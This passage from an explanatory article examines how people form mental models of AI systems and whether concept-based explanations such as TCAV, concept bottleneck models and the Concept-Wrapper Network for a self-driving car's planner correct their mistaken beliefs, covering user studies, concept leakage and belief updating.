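# Mental model alignment: do concept-based explanations correct wrong beliefs about how an AI system behaves?

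## What is a mental model of an AI system, and when is it wrong?

A mental model is a person's picture of how a system works, which they use to explain and predict its behavior. Suppose a self-driving car stops beside a traffic cone, and the driver concludes that the cone made it stop. If the car stopped for some other reason, the driver's mental model is wrong, even though the car behaved safely and the driver saw nothing odd.

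People who use or supervise an AI system rely on mental models of it because they usually cannot inspect the system itself. Many self-driving cars, for example, plan their route with a deep neural network, a program that computes its decisions from a very large set of learned numbers. Even its engineers cannot simply read the reason for a decision from those numbers. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such programs understandable, therefore attach explanations to decisions. A concept-based explanation matches the network's internal activity to human-readable properties, such as "close to cyclist", and shows which of them drove a decision. Its purpose is mental model alignment, which means bringing a person's mental model closer to how the system actually reaches its decisions. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026)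 describes how researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional tried the method in a working robotaxi. Whether the method succeeds depends on what counts as a correct mental model, and the people who shaped the term disagree about that.

### Where the term comes from

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than real time, so that a person can act on what is about to happen. *Reasoning about possibilities* (2024) recounts his example of Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears whose output matches the tides although nothing in it resembles the earth or the moon. On this view, a mental model can produce the right answers without sharing the structure of what it represents.

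In the theory described in *Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010), each mental model represents one possibility, and its structure matches that of the situation as far as it can. People find it hard to keep several possibilities in mind and prefer to think about just one. In one experiment, participants read that all the Frenchmen in a restaurant were gourmets and that some of the gourmets were wine-drinkers. Most concluded that some of the Frenchmen drank wine, which does not follow. When the experimenters replaced the wine-drinkers with Italians, very few participants concluded that some of the Frenchmen were Italians, though the logic is identical. According to Johnson-Laird, people stop once they reach a believable conclusion and look harder for alternatives only when the conclusion seems absurd. The experiments used sentences, not machines, so applying the result to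 drivers is an extrapolation. But it would explain how a driver could wrongly conclude from a single event that a car stopped because of a cone, since a cone is a believable reason to stop.

Johnson-Laird's models can be short-lived, built for a single inference. Research on AI mostly uses the term in a sense closer to that of Donald Norman, who watched people use calculators, text editors, cameras and other devices. His *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983) separates the target system from two descriptions of it: the conceptual model, which a designer or teacher devises to be accurate and complete, and the user's mental model, which develops through use. In his account, mental models are incomplete and unstable, and people confuse similar devices with one another. Mental models can be inaccurate as long as they are functional. His calculator users pressed the clear button several times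 before each new problem on every type of calculator, often knowing that some of the presses did nothing. Only the simplest of the three types needed clearing. The habit rested on a muddled understanding of the machines, but it worked because extra presses did no harm.

Mistaken beliefs about a car on a public road can do more harm, and later definitions put more weight on rare cases. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the explainable AI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, describes a mental model as a "constellation of well-developed knowledge about a system". According to the review, a good mental model helps a user interpret, predict and mentally simulate the system, and understand its limits and boundary conditions.

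### Knowing how it works and predicting what it does

A person can predict how a system behaves without understanding how it works. UC Irvine's *Mental models*, a short course note, distinguishes functional models, which are enough for everyday use, from structural models, which help when something breaks down and are hard to acquire from use alone. For example, a driver can learn to anticipate a car's braking without knowing what triggers it. It is more surprising that a person can understand how a system works and still be unable to predict its behaviour, but this is common with AI.

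*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab et al., 2020) studies a word game in which one player gives one-word hints and the other guesses the target word. The hint-giving program, WordBot, was a neural network with access to a large database of everyday facts, which links Paris to France, the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. Anyone who knew this design would expect good hints for "paris", but WordBot gave "city", "usa" and "plant". The researchers therefore could not describe WordBot accurately from its architecture and training alone, and also had to analyse the hints it gave in play.

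Their description has three parts, which they propose for AI systems in general. Global behaviour is how the system acts across many cases. For example, WordBot did not remember earlier rounds and rarely changed its hints after a wrong guess. Knowledge distribution is which subjects the system handles well or badly. About 11% of WordBot's hints on food and cooking were bad, compared with 35% of its hints on geography. Local behaviour concerns single outputs, such as the fact that a given hint might be an antonym of the target word, as 11% of hints were. The same division applies fairly easily to a self-driving car. A driver may be right about why the car just stopped without knowing which kinds of object it detects poorly.

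Gero and colleagues first had 11 people think aloud while playing, then had 89 online participants play five or ten rounds and answer questions about how they thought WordBot worked. They split the online players at the median number of wins. Those who won less agreed more strongly than those who won more that WordBot adjusted its hints to their guesses (average rating 4.6 against 3.9) and that it remembered past games (4.4 against 3.6). Both beliefs are false, so the less successful players overestimated the program. They also overestimated how often it gave antonyms. The two groups did not differ significantly in their beliefs about what WordBot knew of food, places and pop culture, perhaps because they had played too few rounds to tell.

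Gero and colleagues did not control who won, so their results do not establish that an accurate mental model helps people win. A better picture of WordBot may have led to better guesses, or players who kept failing may have formed a different impression of their partner because they were failing. Familiarity with machine learning or coding did not predict who won, and people who played ten rounds gave no more accurate answers than people who played five.

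### Aligned with what?

A person may be able to predict a system without being able to explain it, or the reverse, so a researcher measuring mental model alignment has to choose what to compare the person's model with. The researcher can use the system's behaviour (whether the car will stop at the next cone), its internal causes (what in the computation produced the stop) or its limits (the situations in which the car should stop but won't). A person may do well on one of these and badly on the others. Full alignment concerns the internal causes, because they determine what the car will do in situations that nobody has yet watched. Behaviour is much easier to check, though, and many experiments only ask people to predict it.

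Alignment is also hard to measure because nobody can observe a user's mental model. In Norman's notation, t is the target system, C(t) is the conceptual model of it, and M(t) is the user's mental model. Psychologists can only reconstruct M(t) from interviews, questionnaires or behaviour, and Norman writes this reconstruction as C(M(t)). In practice, then, an alignment score compares C(M(t)) with C(t), and an error in either makes the score inaccurate. A calculator's manual provides C(t), but researchers have to establish C(t) for a neural network by experiment, as they did with WordBot, and they can get it wrong. C(M(t)) has often rested on weak evidence too. Mueller and colleagues found that few evaluations of explainable AI examined mental models directly, and that those which did relied on self-reports or on interviews after the experiment.

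One way around the problem is to require only that the person's model stay consistent with new evidence, not that it match the system's internals. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*. They count an explanation as successful if it leaves the person with a coherent mental model, meaning one that further observations of the system do not contradict. The useful observations are contrast cases, in which something about the situation has changed.

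Their running example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera led the software to classify a 20 km/h sign as a 50 km/h sign. The car drove at 50, hit a bump that it could not observe, lost its steering and crashed. Someone who understands this should expect the car to slow to 20 if the camera is clean. If the debris stays but the bump is removed, they should expect the car to still drive at 50 but not crash. Another person might believe that the software ignores speed limits. That belief also explains the accident, and it is contradicted only when the person sees the car slow down at the sign with a clean camera.

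After such a contradiction, the person can revise the mental model and test it again. Jacovi and colleagues treat this whole cycle as the explanation, so a contradiction does not mean that the explanation has failed for good. They deliberately leave truth out of the definition. A faithful explanation, one that reports what actually produced the decision, helps a person reach coherence but is not strictly necessary for it. They argue that complete faithfulness is probably unattainable in human-readable form, and that people accept explanations from one another without a guarantee of it. They consider an explanation correct enough if a sufficient search finds no contradiction.

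The word "sufficient" makes this condition weak. A driver who believes that cones make the car stop can keep that belief indefinitely if they only see it stop where a cone and the true cause occur together, and by this standard the driver's model is coherent. How strict the condition is therefore depends on which cases someone chooses to try. The cases that matter are those in which the believed cause and other possible causes would lead to different behaviour.

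### Three ways to be wrong

The driver beside the traffic cone is wrong about what made the car stop. The driver will therefore expect stops at cones where the car drives on, and will be unprepared for stops where there is no cone. In principle, this is the easiest error to expose, by putting a cone by the road with nothing else around and seeing what the car does.

A person can also be wrong about a system's limits. Adaptive cruise control, found in many cars, holds the speed the driver sets and slows down to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead. The questionnaire given to car owners in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) includes the false statement that the system reacts to stationary objects in the road, such as a construction cone. Someone who believes this may understand very well how the system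 follows a car, and ordinary motorway driving will not correct the mistake, because drivers rarely meet a cone in their lane.

The third error is making the right prediction for the wrong reason. During the trial of the MIT and Motional method, the test car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, as the safety driver, who takes over if the car drives unsafely, expected. The driver assumed that the car had detected the cyclist. According to MIT News, the explanations revealed that the planner, the software that chooses the car's path, could not properly detect the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. A separate emergency braking procedure stopped the car when it got too close. If the driver had been tested only on predicting whether the car would stop, every answer would have been correct. But a driver who knew that only the emergency brake was preventing a collision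 would have a reason to slow down or take over sooner instead of waiting.

### What a weak mental model costs a driver

Evidence that such errors affect safety comes mostly from simpler systems than self-driving cars. *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020) tested 78 experienced drivers in a full-cab simulator at the University of Iowa, with 39 in a "strong" mental model group and 39 in a "weak" one. Both groups learned how to switch on and adjust adaptive cruise control, but only the strong group received detailed information about what the system does and where it fails. On a test of understanding before the drive, the strong group averaged 93% and the weak group 66%.

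The drive included three events in which the cruise control did not respond to an obstacle: a work zone, a slow motorcycle, and a vehicle ahead that had drifted to one side of its lane. The two groups were equally likely to switch the system off for the work zone and the drifting vehicle, but drivers with strong mental models were more likely to do so for the motorcycle. Among drivers who switched it off, those with weak mental models reacted more slowly in all three events and came much closer to the obstacle. Collisions were rare overall but more frequent in the weak group. In a fourth event, the system did respond, by slowing behind a slow vehicle, and the two groups took equally long to intervene. This contrast fits the researchers' interpretation that drivers with weak mental models lost time because they were unsure whether the car would act.

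The study measured driving, which makes it stronger evidence than a quiz, because a driver cannot brake in time for a motorcycle by repeating a lesson about motorcycles. However, the researchers did not assign drivers to groups at random. They formed the groups from answers to a screening questionnaire and then trained them differently, so part of the gap may reflect what the strong group already knew or what sort of drivers they already were.

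Carney and colleagues studied how drivers learn from experience, recruiting 39 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. They tested the drivers' understanding six times over six months and analyzed data from 37. At the end, 27 completed a simulator drive; most of the missing drives were due to the pandemic. Among those 27, scores on the final test did not predict how quickly a driver responded in any of the three events.

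The researchers attributed this to the small sample. With 27 drivers, a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link, although the estimates for the work zone and the drifting vehicle were close to zero. The owners had also learned on various makes of car and then drove a simulated system modelled on one particular Toyota, so some of them may have understood their own car's system fairly well but not the simulated one. When the researchers pooled these drivers with the earlier strong and weak groups, higher scores did go with faster responses in all three events. But pooling brought back two groups that the researchers had deliberately made different and whose response times already differed, which weakens this result. The link between understanding and safe driving is therefore reasonably well supported for large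 differences in understanding, such as between scores of 66% and 93%, but unproven for the smaller differences among ordinary owners.

Over six months of ownership, average scores rose only from 69% to 75%, a change that fell just short of significance. They were still far below what a short, detailed introduction had produced in the strong group. From the start, the owners answered about 90% of questions about the system's functions correctly. They knew less about its limits, where their scores rose from 58% to 66%. Their confidence rose faster than their knowledge. Twelve of the 37 owners finished with an average score of 67% and an average confidence of 90%. Over the six months, their scores had fallen by about 4 points while their confidence had risen by more than 18.

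## How do concept-based explanations work?

The study of new car owners found that ordinary driving teaches people little about what a system cannot do. An explanation can teach them this if it reports what happened inside the system. To produce one, somebody has to connect the network's numbers to words a driver understands.

### From highlighted pixels to concepts

A saliency map, a common way to explain a network that classifies pictures, highlights the pixels whose change would most affect the output. A map of a street scene might highlight the area around a cyclist. This shows a driver where the important pixels are, but the highlighted area would look much the same whether the network had responded to a cyclist, to an obstacle of any kind or to a shadow on the road.

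In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested how much people learn from saliency maps. They trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a caption printed on them. In some training sets the caption always named the right object, and in others a random word often replaced it. The researchers then tested each network on pictures without captions to work out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps from two of the networks and rated how important the picture and the caption had been. The workers identified the more important one only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

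Kim and colleagues proposed an alternative, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which starts from a concept that a person chooses, such as "striped". The analyst runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through the trained network. At any layer, each picture produces a list of activations, which is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A linear classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the striped points from the random ones. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to this boundary, toward the striped points. Moving along v makes the activations more like those that striped things produce.

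The analyst then asks whether a small step along v would raise the network's score for "zebra". Let f(x) be the activations for picture x, and h the zebra score computed from them. The sensitivity to stripes is the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, and the TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. If S(x) is positive for 90 out of 100 zebra pictures, "striped" scores 0.9 for zebras. Even a random set of pictures yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures. They discard a concept if its scores do not differ consistently from 0.5.

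In the caption experiment, TCAV scores closely matched what the networks relied on. But the workers saw only saliency maps, so the experiment does not show whether people would have done better with concept scores. A TCAV score also describes a whole class of pictures, so it suits an engineer auditing a network better than a driver who wants to know why the car has just stopped.

### Making the decision pass through concepts

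TCAV measures a concept's influence on a network but provides no way to change it. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that graded diabetic eye disease and often rated mild cases as moderate. They found that, for mild cases, the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. A doctor who saw this wanted to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight.

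In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built the concepts into the network instead. The first part, g, turns an input x into a layer of concept scores, called the concept bottleneck. The second part, f, makes the prediction from those scores alone, so the output is f(g(x)). One of their networks graded arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. If the network mistakes a flaw in the image for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that score and the grade will change. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still defines these models by their use of intermediate, "ideally human-understandable" concepts.

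Training such a network requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the right answer. Koh and colleagues compared several ways to train it. Independent training fits f to the true concept labels, so f receives g's imperfect scores only when the network is in use. Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to g's scores. Joint training fits both together by minimising the prediction error plus λ times the concept error. A small λ lets the concept scores depart from their labels when that improves the network's predictions.

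The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, where the joint network had a typical error of 0.42 grades, against 0.44 for an ordinary network. On a harder task, telling apart 200 bird species by 112 attributes such as wing colour, the ordinary network got 17.5% of the birds wrong, the joint network 19.9% and the independent one 24.0%. Koh and colleagues attribute the joint network's advantage over the independent one to its ability to modify the concepts. This ability also makes it less certain that a score still measures the concept it is labelled with.

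Most networks in use have no concept bottleneck, and building one from scratch takes substantial resources. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to add one to a trained network. If the training data has no concept labels, their method can use concepts from other datasets or from descriptions in ordinary language. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) sets out the steps. An analyst finds a direction for each concept in the network's activations, much as in TCAV, and scores each new input along these directions. The analyst then trains a new final layer to predict the answer from the scores. If accuracy drops, the analyst can add a residual connection, which passes the original activations to the final layer alongside the scores. This restores the network's performance but makes the explanation less faithful,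 because the decision no longer depends on the concepts alone.

A bottleneck added after training can also use only the concepts that the network has already learned to represent. Koh and colleagues found that their bottleneck networks got about 3% of bird attributes wrong, while a linear classifier reading the same attributes from an ordinary network got about 9% wrong.

*Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) uses examples instead of named properties. Its prototype-wrapper network (PW-Net) relates the current situation to specific past ones, so its explanations have the form "this is like that case". Two of the three researchers later developed the MIT and Motional method, which replaces individual cases with types of situation.

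Newer methods rely less on lists of concepts that people draw up in advance. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a method that extracts recurring patterns from a trained network's activity, has a multimodal language model name and score them, and builds the bottleneck from a selection of them. MIT's *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* (2026) reports on a similar approach that derives the bottleneck from the model's internal mechanisms. It is hard to tell whether such methods are more faithful to how the network works. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) examined leading methods that find concepts without human labels and concluded that their reported gains in faithfulness were artificial. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) likewise warn that concept explanations added after training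 do not always reflect how the network works.

### How CW-Net chooses a path

The MIT and Motional method is the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. It appeared in *Nature* in September 2026, but it uses the older approach of a fixed list of concepts with human-readable labels. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version in detail.

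CW-Net wraps around an existing planner, which the researchers had trained on 80 hours of expert human driving. The planner does not receive camera images. Other software has already turned the sensor data into a symbolic description of the scene, s, which includes the map, the route and the other road users. The original planner then works as follows:

1. A scene encoder, H, compresses the description into a list of numbers, h.
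2. A trajectory generator, G, proposes 146 candidate paths, τ_1 to τ_146.
3. A second encoder, E, combines h with each path τ_i to produce another list of numbers, z_i. This represents what following that path in that scene would involve.
4. A reward layer, R, gives each z_i a single score, r_i, which is higher the more closely the path resembles human driving.
5. The car follows the path with the highest score.

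CW-Net keeps the first three steps and replaces R with two new parts. A concept classifier, C, converts each z_i into a list of scores, c_i, one for each concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" or "close to cyclist". A new reward layer, R', computes the path's reward from only those scores. The reward is therefore r'_i = R'(C(E(h, τ_i))), and the car follows the path with the highest r'_i. A screen in the car shows the chosen path's concept scores as percentages.

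The researchers kept H, G and E fixed and trained C and R' together using two losses. The concept loss compares the classifier's scores with labels for the type of scene. Kenny and colleagues used a focal loss, which in its standard form is −(1 − p)^γ log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. The first factor shrinks the loss on examples that the classifier already gets right, so training concentrates on the hard ones. If γ is 2, an example with p = 0.9 keeps only 1% of its ordinary loss, while one with p = 0.1 keeps 81%.

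The trajectory loss is a cross-entropy that trains CW-Net to prefer the same path as the original planner. In the usual form, the rewards are converted to probabilities, p_i = exp(r'_i) / Σ_j exp(r'_j), and the loss is −log p_k, where k is the path that the original planner chose. Because the target is the planner's choice and not a human driver's, CW-Net should reproduce the planner's faults as well as its skill. This is an advantage for an explanation, since a wrapper that drove better than the planner would hide the mistakes that a safety driver needs to know about.

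### One decision worked through

Suppose there are only two candidate paths, one that keeps the current speed and one that brakes to a stop. Suppose also that R' multiplies the three concept scores by weights of 2, 0.5 and 1 and adds the results. All the numbers here are invented.

| Path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Close to cyclist | Reward r' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
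| Keep speed | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.75 |
| Brake | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 2.00 |

The car brakes because 2.00 is higher than 0.75. If the original planner also chose to brake, the trajectory loss is small, about 0.25. If it chose to keep its speed, the loss is about 1.50, and training would adjust C and R' to make braking less likely in such a scene.

The bottleneck lets an engineer check which concept made the car brake. If the engineer lowers the braking path's score for "approaching stopped vehicle" from 0.8 to 0.1, the path's reward falls to 0.6 and the car keeps its speed. If the engineer instead lowers the path's score for "close to another vehicle" from 0.6 to zero, its reward is 1.7 and the car still brakes.

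The screen would show 80% for the stopped vehicle, 60% for the nearby vehicle and 10% for the cyclist. The nearby vehicle accounts for only 0.05 of the 1.25 difference between the two rewards, because its score is almost the same for both paths, but a driver who sees 60% might reasonably conclude that it had a lot to do with the stop. The decision depends on how the chosen path differs from the others and on a set of weights, but the driver sees only the percentages for the chosen path.

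### Running the classifier beside the planner

Kenny and colleagues also built a second variant, in which the original reward layer R still chooses the path. The concept classifier takes the same z_i as input in parallel, and its scores are only shown on the screen, so adding it cannot make the car drive worse.

For the same reason, its explanations are less certain to be faithful. If an engineer changed a concept score in this variant, the car would still follow the same path. The score indicates that the planner's internal activity contains information about, say, a nearby vehicle, but the planner may not use that information in a given decision. Koh and colleagues note that editing a concept also does not change the prediction in networks that predict concepts as a side task.

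This matters for the road tests because the car used the parallel variant in one of the three episodes that Kenny and colleagues report, when it kept stopping near parked vehicles. The explanation for the stops may well have been right, but the architecture does not guarantee it.

### How well CW-Net recognised its concepts

Even with the classifier in the decision path, the screen is informative only if the scores track the concepts they are named after. In the 2024 version, the scores tracked those concepts poorly. On driving data that Kenny and colleagues had held back from training, the classifier's accuracy was 54%, averaged across concepts. By the same average, it detected 77% of real cases (recall), and 23% of its detections were correct (precision).

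Precision for the concepts that featured in the road tests was no better than the average. It was 0.10 for "close to another vehicle" and 0.20 for "approaching stopped vehicle", so four out of five reports of the latter were wrong by the dataset's labels. For "close to cyclist", the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.00, so the classifier did not correctly identify any cyclist scenes.

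Precision is low partly because some events are rare. Suppose that a car approaches a stopped vehicle in 20 out of 1,000 scenes. A classifier that detects 15 of these but also wrongly reports an approach in 60 of the other 980 scenes has a precision of only 20%, although it is right about more than 93% of all scenes. However, the mean accuracy is 54%, so rarity is unlikely to be the whole reason. Incomplete labels could also contribute, since a correct report counts as an error if nobody labelled that scene with the concept. In either case, a high percentage on the driver's screen is not a reliable estimate of the chance that the named thing is on the road.

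CW-Net reproduced the planner's choices far better than it recognised its concepts. It chose the same path as the original planner in about 94 to 95% of cases, and its scores on a standard driving benchmark differed from the planner's by less than 1%. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, an article for Motional, repeats the 1% figure as evidence that the explanations do not reduce performance. This is a fair claim about driving quality, but the two planners still choose different paths in about one decision in twenty.

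The *Nature* version may recognise concepts better. According to MIT News, the researchers trained it on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts, which lets it identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. But neither MIT News nor Tomov gives precision or recall for individual concepts. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, a newsletter report on the *Nature* paper, notes that the published supplement still contains errors in concept classification, but gives no numbers. The 2024 figures are therefore the most specific in these accounts, and they may not hold for the later version.

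### Is the explanation "causally faithful"?

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the final decision depends only on the concept scores. Tomov makes the stronger claim that if the car brakes, a given concept triggered the braking.

The narrower claim is correct for the main variant. R' receives only the concept scores, so changing them can change the path, as in the worked example. If a language model instead watched the car and wrote a plausible reason for each stop, there would be no assurance that those reasons affected the path. Tomov's version is too strong, because the planner is not the only thing that can stop the car. Tomov's article reports that the backup safety system braked in the cyclist test.

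A larger problem is that a concept score may not match the concept it is named after. Koh and colleagues note that editing a score shows how the model responds to the score, not how it would respond to the real thing. They add that when concept accuracy is low, the scores need not match the true concepts and editing them may not give meaningful results. In CW-Net, the score labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" does affect the braking. Renaming it "unit 7" would not change how the car drives or make the explanation less causal, but the driver would learn nothing from it. The name makes the explanation useful to a driver, but the score's effect on braking does not show that the name is accurate.

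The low precision has two possible causes. In some scenes, the planner may be treating an empty road as though a stopped vehicle were ahead. The classifier's report is then wrong about the road but correctly describes the planner's state, which a safety driver needs to know. In other scenes, the planner may be in a normal state that the classifier mislabels, and the driver will then form a false belief about the planner. Comparing the scores with labels for the road cannot separate these cases, because both count as false alarms.

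Low scores are ambiguous too. In the cyclist test, the low score for "close to cyclist" correctly suggested that the planner wasn't taking cyclists into account, since it lacked the input features to do so. But a classifier with an F1 of 0.00 would probably also give a low score beside a cyclist whom the planner had taken into account. Kenny and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the classifier's failure, too few training scenes with cyclists and an ineffective focal loss, and neither would show that the planner ignores cyclists. It took a separate analysis of the planner to establish that it does.

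Another limit, which Kenny and colleagues acknowledge, is that CW-Net can show that a scene resembles training scenes labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", but not why it resembles them. The driver learns how the planner classified the scene but still has to guess which feature of the road caused the mistake.

### Concept leakage

A concept score can be wrong because the classifier is poor. It can also carry information unrelated to its name, which researchers call concept leakage. For example, a bird classifier might have a score for "black wings" that is typically 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. A person would read both values as "yes" and conclude that black wings cannot distinguish the two species, but the final layer can learn that 0.97 means raven. The explanation "black wings" is then causally faithful, because the score determined the answer, but it misleads the reader about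 why the classifier chose raven.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) traced concept scores back to the inputs that produced them and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in those inputs. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) credits them and Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) with showing that unwanted information can pass through the bottleneck. Joint training encourages this because the final layer gains accuracy from any useful difference in the scores, and the concept loss barely penalises a difference between 0.91 and 0.97 if both are on the correct side of the threshold.

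CW-Net trains C and R' jointly, and its design makes the problem hard to avoid. R' has to rank 146 paths through the same scene using only their concept scores, but "close to cyclist" is a label for the whole scene. If the scores depended only on whether the label was true, all 146 paths would receive the same reward and the car could not choose between them. The scores must therefore contain information about each path that the label does not describe.

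This information could be fairly harmless. A path's score for "approaching stopped vehicle" might measure how closely the path resembles what drivers do in that situation, so that braking paths score higher. A driver could easily understand that. But scene labels do not train the classifier to make this distinction between paths, and R' can use any other difference that helps it match the original planner.

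The 2024 results are consistent with substantial leakage. R' picked the planner's preferred path about 94 to 95% of the time, using the same scores that identified stopped vehicles with a precision of 0.20. Random choice among 146 paths would match the planner less than 1% of the time, although a fairer baseline may be much higher if the planner usually picks the same few paths. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches R' would test for leakage directly. If CW-Net then stopped agreeing with the planner, its choices must have depended on fine differences in the scores that the concept names do not convey.

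The simplest remedy is independent training, in which the final layer learns from true concept labels and so never learns to use extra information hidden in the concept scores. In Koh and colleagues' bird results, the independent network made about a fifth more errors than the joint one. CW-Net could not use independent training without new labels that describe paths as well as scenes. Adding more concepts would also help, because hidden information improves the network's performance less when the listed concepts already contain what the task requires. A residual connection instead lets the extra information bypass the bottleneck openly, but the concepts then only partly explain the network's decisions.

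None of these remedies has fully solved leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) is devoted to the problem. The newer MIT method, which draws its concepts from the model itself, still has it, and its developers are considering further bottleneck modules to keep unwanted concepts from leaking through.

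## How can an explanation replace a wrong belief?

Suppose the driver who blames the traffic cone reads "approaching stopped vehicle" on CW-Net's screen, and the label is right: the planner braked as though a stopped vehicle were ahead, when there was none. The driver may accept the label and still believe that the cone made the car stop. They may think that the car had two reasons to stop, or that it mistook the cone for a vehicle. The screen shows nothing about the cone, and a true statement replaces a false belief only if the person notices that the two conflict.

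The old belief can survive even when the person does notice. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) describes the Knowledge Revision Components framework, a theory of how readers revise mistaken knowledge. It assumes that nothing in long-term memory is ever erased. A correction is stored alongside the mistake, and the two compete whenever something brings the subject to mind. On this view, a driver could accept the explanation and still recall the old belief at the next cone.

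Psychologists, robotics researchers and educators have each worked on what it takes for the correction to win, and their answers lead to different designs.

### Updating a belief by degrees

One answer treats a belief as a probability that new evidence raises or lowers. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people start by expecting an AI to make the same decisions as they would. When they see an explanation, they compare it with the one they would have given themselves. The theory covers programs that label pictures and explain themselves with saliency maps. If x is the picture, c a possible label and e the map, then

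P(c | e, x) ∝ P(c | x) p(e | c, x).

The first term on the right, the prior, is how likely the person thought it was, before seeing any explanation, that the AI chose label c. The second, the likelihood, is the probability that the person would have offered map e to justify that label. Yang and colleagues calculate the likelihood as λ exp(−λ(1 − s)), where s is the similarity between the AI's map and maps that people draw, and λ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less similar. If λ were 5, a map with a similarity of 0.9 to people's drawings for "quill" and 0.5 to their drawings for "toaster" would favour "quill" by about seven to one.

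To test this, the researchers chose 89 pictures. An image classifier had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 wrongly. For each picture, participants guessed which of two labels the classifier had given. A control group of 41 saw only the pictures, and 46 others also saw saliency maps. Separate groups drew the regions they thought would justify each label.

The control group expected the AI to be right in 73% of trials, more than twice as often as it was. People found the pictures easy, so this fits the idea that they project their own judgement onto the AI. The saliency maps raised the share of correct guesses about the AI's label by about 14 percentage points on the pictures it got wrong, but lowered it by about 3 points on those it got right. For 33 of the 89 pictures, people predicted the AI's label less accurately with the map than without it.

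The theory's predictions correlated closely with people's answers across pictures (rank correlation 0.86), for harmful maps as well as helpful ones. This correlation somewhat overstates how well the theory accounts for the effect of explanations, because the theory uses the control group's answers as its prior, and those probably predict part of the other group's answers regardless of what the maps showed. But the full theory predicted the answers significantly better than the prior alone.

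Yang and colleagues studied labels, not the causes of braking, so applying their formula to the driver extends it. In this invented example, the driver is fairly sure that the cone caused the braking, and the screen then shows "stopped vehicle". The driver thinks the screen would show this 80% of the time if the cause were a phantom vehicle (one that the planner responds to but that isn't there), and 10% of the time otherwise.

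| Possible cause | Belief before | Chance of this display if it is the cause | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Phantom vehicle | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Something else | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The last column shows each product divided by their total, 0.17. Belief in the cone falls from 0.70 to 0.41, and belief in the phantom vehicle rises from 0.10 to 0.47. The driver now leans towards the right answer but is far from sure.

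This calculation depends on how reliable the display seems to the driver, not on whether it is right. If the cone had stopped the car and the classifier had mislabelled the planner's state, the driver's belief would have shifted by the same amount, but away from the truth. A sceptical driver who put the two chances at 0.4 and 0.2 would still give the cone a probability of 0.64. A trusting driver who saw the same message at a second stop, and treated it as fresh evidence, would give the phantom vehicle a probability of 0.88. This would be a mistake if the classifier mislabels the same kind of scene every time, because the second message would then add little evidence to the first.

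The effect of the message also depends on how the driver thinks the display works. Suppose the driver thinks the car mistakes cones for vehicles, so it would also show "stopped vehicle" when stopping for a cone. The chance in the first row is then 0.8 instead of 0.1, and the same true message strengthens the wrong belief about the cone, raising it to 0.85.

The display should therefore show how often its labels are right, so that drivers know how much to rely on them. It should also show something the driver would not expect to see if the old belief were true. Explanations should help most where the system makes mistakes, because that is where people go wrong by assuming it thinks as they do.

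### Finding the smallest correction

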